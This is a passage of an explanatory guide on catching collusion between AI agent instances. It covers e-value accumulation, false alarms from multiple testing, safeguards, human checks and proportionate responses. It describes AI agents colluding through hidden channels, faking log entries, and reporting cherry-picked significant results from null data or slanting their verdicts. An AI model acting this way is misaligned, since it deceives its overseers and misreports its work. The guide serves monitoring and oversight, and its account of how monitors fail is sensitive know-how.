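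By Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that such a total *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the watchdog continues. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game and stops on reaching $1,000. The gambler's average final holdings cannot exceed $1, so at most one such gambler in a thousand can reach $1,000. The watchdog can therefore check the total after every purchase and stop whenever it likes. If it raises an alarm only when the total reaches 1,000, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.1%.

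The freedom to stop at any time means that the watchdog needs more purchases to reach the same level of significance. If it had planned from the start to examine exactly 200 purchases, the 124 matches would have passed the 0.1% level, with a p-value of about 0.04%. Without a fixed stopping point, the total must reach 1,000 to pass that level, and it was only 284. At the same rate of matches, it would pass 1,000 after about 245 purchases.

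Many of the tests in earlier sections produce p-values, not bets. Vovk and Wang give a formula that converts a p-value into a valid e-value:

e = (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²)

For p = 0.001, ln p is −6.908. The top of the fraction is 0.992 and the bottom is 0.0477, so e is about 20.8. The watchdog can multiply the e-values of independent sessions. Two sessions with p = 0.001 give about 432, which is below the 1,000 needed at the 0.1% level, and three give about 9,000, which is above it.

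| p-value in every session | E-value per session | Sessions needed to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | Never |
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 21 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 118 | 2 |

Unremarkable sessions also count toward the total, and a watchdog that left them out would lose the guarantee. If six sessions with p = 0.5 came before three with p = 0.001, the total would reach only about 610.

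The choice of formula matters too. Vovk and Wang mention another one that does not give a valid e-value, because it uses whichever conversion is most favourable for the observed p-value. It turns 0.001 into 53, which would make two sessions seem enough. If the watchdog had committed in advance to exactly two sessions, it would not need e-values. It could use Fisher's method, an older way to combine independent p-values, which would give a combined p-value of 0.0015% for two results of 0.001.

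Rose and colleagues include this kind of accumulation in their framework for detecting collusion, but have not yet tested it. The conversion requires a true p-value, so a probe's suspicion score between 0 and 1 can't be used until the watchdog has compared it with the scores of innocent cases. *E-valuator* (2025) instead builds its running total directly from the scores an AI verifier gives an agent after each step. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that E-valuator can also estimate a less strict threshold from past cases. The less strict threshold catches more, but an unlucky sample of past cases can push the false-positive rate above its target.

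Several e-values from the same logs should be averaged, not multiplied. Vovk and Wang show that the average is a valid e-value however the individual e-values depend on each other. If a test of wording gives 21 and a test of timing on the same messages gives 9, the combined e-value is 15, not the product, 189.

Finally, a threshold of 1,000 limits the risk of a false accusation only when testing a single pair. If the watchdog keeps a running total for all 499,500 pairs, up to about 500 innocent pairs may eventually cross it. To keep the chance of accusing any innocent pair below 5%, the watchdog would need a threshold of about ten million, which takes six sessions with p = 0.001 to reach instead of three.

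### Searching until something looks damning

A watchdog that examines five kinds of trace in ten time windows for 20 kinds of task runs 1,000 tests on one pair of instances. If the tests are independent, an innocent pair has a 63% chance of failing at least one at the 0.1% level. The watchdog may then report only that failure without meaning to deceive. For example, an AI model asked to look for collusion may regard the other 999 results as dead ends.

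AI agents do this readily when analysing data. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time, whereas honest testing at the same significance level would do so 5% of the time. Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses, but this didn't solve the problem because they had chosen which analyses to count after seeing the data.

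The final report may look faultless. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about questions such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs tended to reach opposing conclusions from the same data, even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real connection. Yet 86% of the analyses passed review by another AI model. Humans reviewed a sample of 40 analyses, and for 78% of these, most reviewers found no major error. The reviewers saw only the analysis each agent chose.

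An agent can also slant its verdict without changing its numbers. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told agents to favour results that supported a hypothesis. The estimates barely changed, but one of the two agents reversed its conclusion. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) gives examples of agents that found no relationship in several models, then answered "yes" because another model's result looked significant. A human should therefore read the watchdog's figures before its conclusion.

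Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that works because an AI analyst, unlike a human one, can start again with no memory of its first attempt. They rerun the analyst many times on random parts of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. Suppose an AI watchdog chooses a particular timing test in 2% of all reruns, but in 20% of the reruns where that test gives at least as strong evidence of coordination as it did originally. The correction multiplies the reported p-value by the ratio of these rates, which is 10, so 0.001 becomes 0.01. In their simulations, this brought the rate of false findings close to the intended 5%. The correction assumes that nobody adjusted the analyst's instructions after seeing the early results.

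### Safeguards

The most direct protection is to fix the test in advance. Before the data exist, the watchdog gives a human a dated plan that names the pairs, the period, the statistic, the direction that counts as suspicious, the controls and the threshold. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues did something similar in their replay test, using one batch of trusted replies to decide which events would count as suspicious and a separate batch to measure how often those events occur innocently.

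A plan made in advance cannot cover a code that nobody has thought of, so the watchdog also needs to explore. It can search old logs in any way it likes, as long as it then tests its best finding on fresh data. An innocent pair that failed one of 1,000 tests by chance has only a 0.1% chance of failing the same test again. But an innocent pair can still fail again if the cause is lasting, such as a template that the instances use every week.

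The watchdog should also hand over its logs, its code and a record of every analysis it tried, including those that found nothing. The company's own software should record the logs, since agents have faked entries before. It should also store a digital fingerprint of the logs so that later changes can be detected.

Someone else should then repeat the analysis from the raw logs, preferably with new code, because rerunning the same program would repeat any mistakes in it, such as the one Murtuza found behind the first wiki result.

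It also makes sense to test the watchdog's whole procedure, including how it searches for evidence. A human can mix known-innocent cases with real ones, without telling the watchdog which is which, and count how many of the innocent ones it accuses. If it accuses none of 100 independent innocent cases, the human can be 95% confident that it accuses fewer than 3% of such cases. The human can also plant cases of collusion and count how many the watchdog misses.

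### What a person can check

A human does not have to understand every calculation to test an accusation. For most kinds of evidence, there is something to count, read or repeat:

| Evidence | What a person can do | What still needs expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual wording | Count the suspect words in both sets of messages | Whether the innocent messages are comparable |
| Replay with the recorded seed | Rerun a few replies and compare the words | Whether the logs and the trusted copy are genuine |
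| Paraphrasing | Toss the coins, and read some rewrites for lost facts | Whether the control messages match |
| Recipient gains more than an outsider | Read the message and try to answer the question | Whether the outsider reads as well as the recipient |
| Correlated behaviour | Recount a page of the log and shuffle it by hand | Whether the instances share an innocent cause |
| Random secret | Toss the coins, keep the results sealed and count the matches | Whether the secret had a permitted route |
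| Harmful outcomes | Recalculate what a few decisions cost | What honest instances would have done |
| Internal activity | Check the scores on cases whose answer is known | Almost everything else |

The random-secret test is the easiest to verify, because the human can produce the secret, hide it from the watchdog and count the matches without any AI system's help. A probe score is the hardest to verify. No one can recognize collusion by looking at 5,120 numbers, so the human can judge the probe only by its track record.

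Reading a random sample is a useful check on anything the watchdog has sorted or labelled. Murtuza checked 132 of the wiki edits that a program had classed as communication, and each contained at least one clear sign, such as "relay" or "confirmed". If many had been ordinary edits, the count of 4,320 would have been unreliable. The human should choose the sample, because the watchdog might pick its most convincing cases.

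### Matching the response to the evidence

The evidence needed for a response depends on the cost of being wrong. If acting against an innocent pair of instances costs c and leaving a colluding pair alone costs L, acting is worthwhile when the probability of collusion is above c/(c + L). Suppose undetected collusion would cost $10,000. A closer look that costs $100 is then justified when the probability of collusion is above 1%. Cutting a channel at a cost of $2,500 requires a probability above 20%, and a measure that costs $90,000 requires one above 90%.

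**Closer scrutiny** therefore needs very little evidence. The 7% alarm from the first example is enough to justify preserving the logs, having a person read them and running a second test. OpenAI already works in stages like this, according to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*. In about five months, its monitor reviewed tens of millions of records of coding agents at work. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to human reviewers, and none reached the highest level. Many of the 1,000 came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests.

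**Cutting or restricting a channel** requires more evidence, such as an alarm that recurs on fresh data after the watchdog has ruled out the obvious shared causes. The company does not have to prove intent, because it can restore the channel later. It can also start with a milder restriction, such as paraphrasing the messages or replacing free text with a fixed form. If a random-secret test is positive and someone else has reproduced the result, the company should close the route even if the leak was accidental, because the information should not have passed.

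Withdrawing a model affects every instance of it, including those that did not coordinate. Correlated behaviour or an odd probe score should not be enough to justify this, much as courts require more than parallel conduct before they find an illegal agreement. The company would need repeated evidence that information passed, evidence of harm, and a reason to think the model itself is the cause. It can test the last of these by giving fresh copies new prompts and separate files. If the fresh copies also coordinate, removing the original pair will not solve the problem. If they don't, the cause probably lies in the original pair's instructions, files or shared history, which the company can correct without withdrawing the model.

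The potential harm can change this order. If two instances control something dangerous, such as payments or access to other companies' systems, waiting for three independent sessions may do more harm than a false alarm. The company can suspend both instances immediately on weak evidence, as long as it treats the suspension as a precaution and continues to test whether they colluded.
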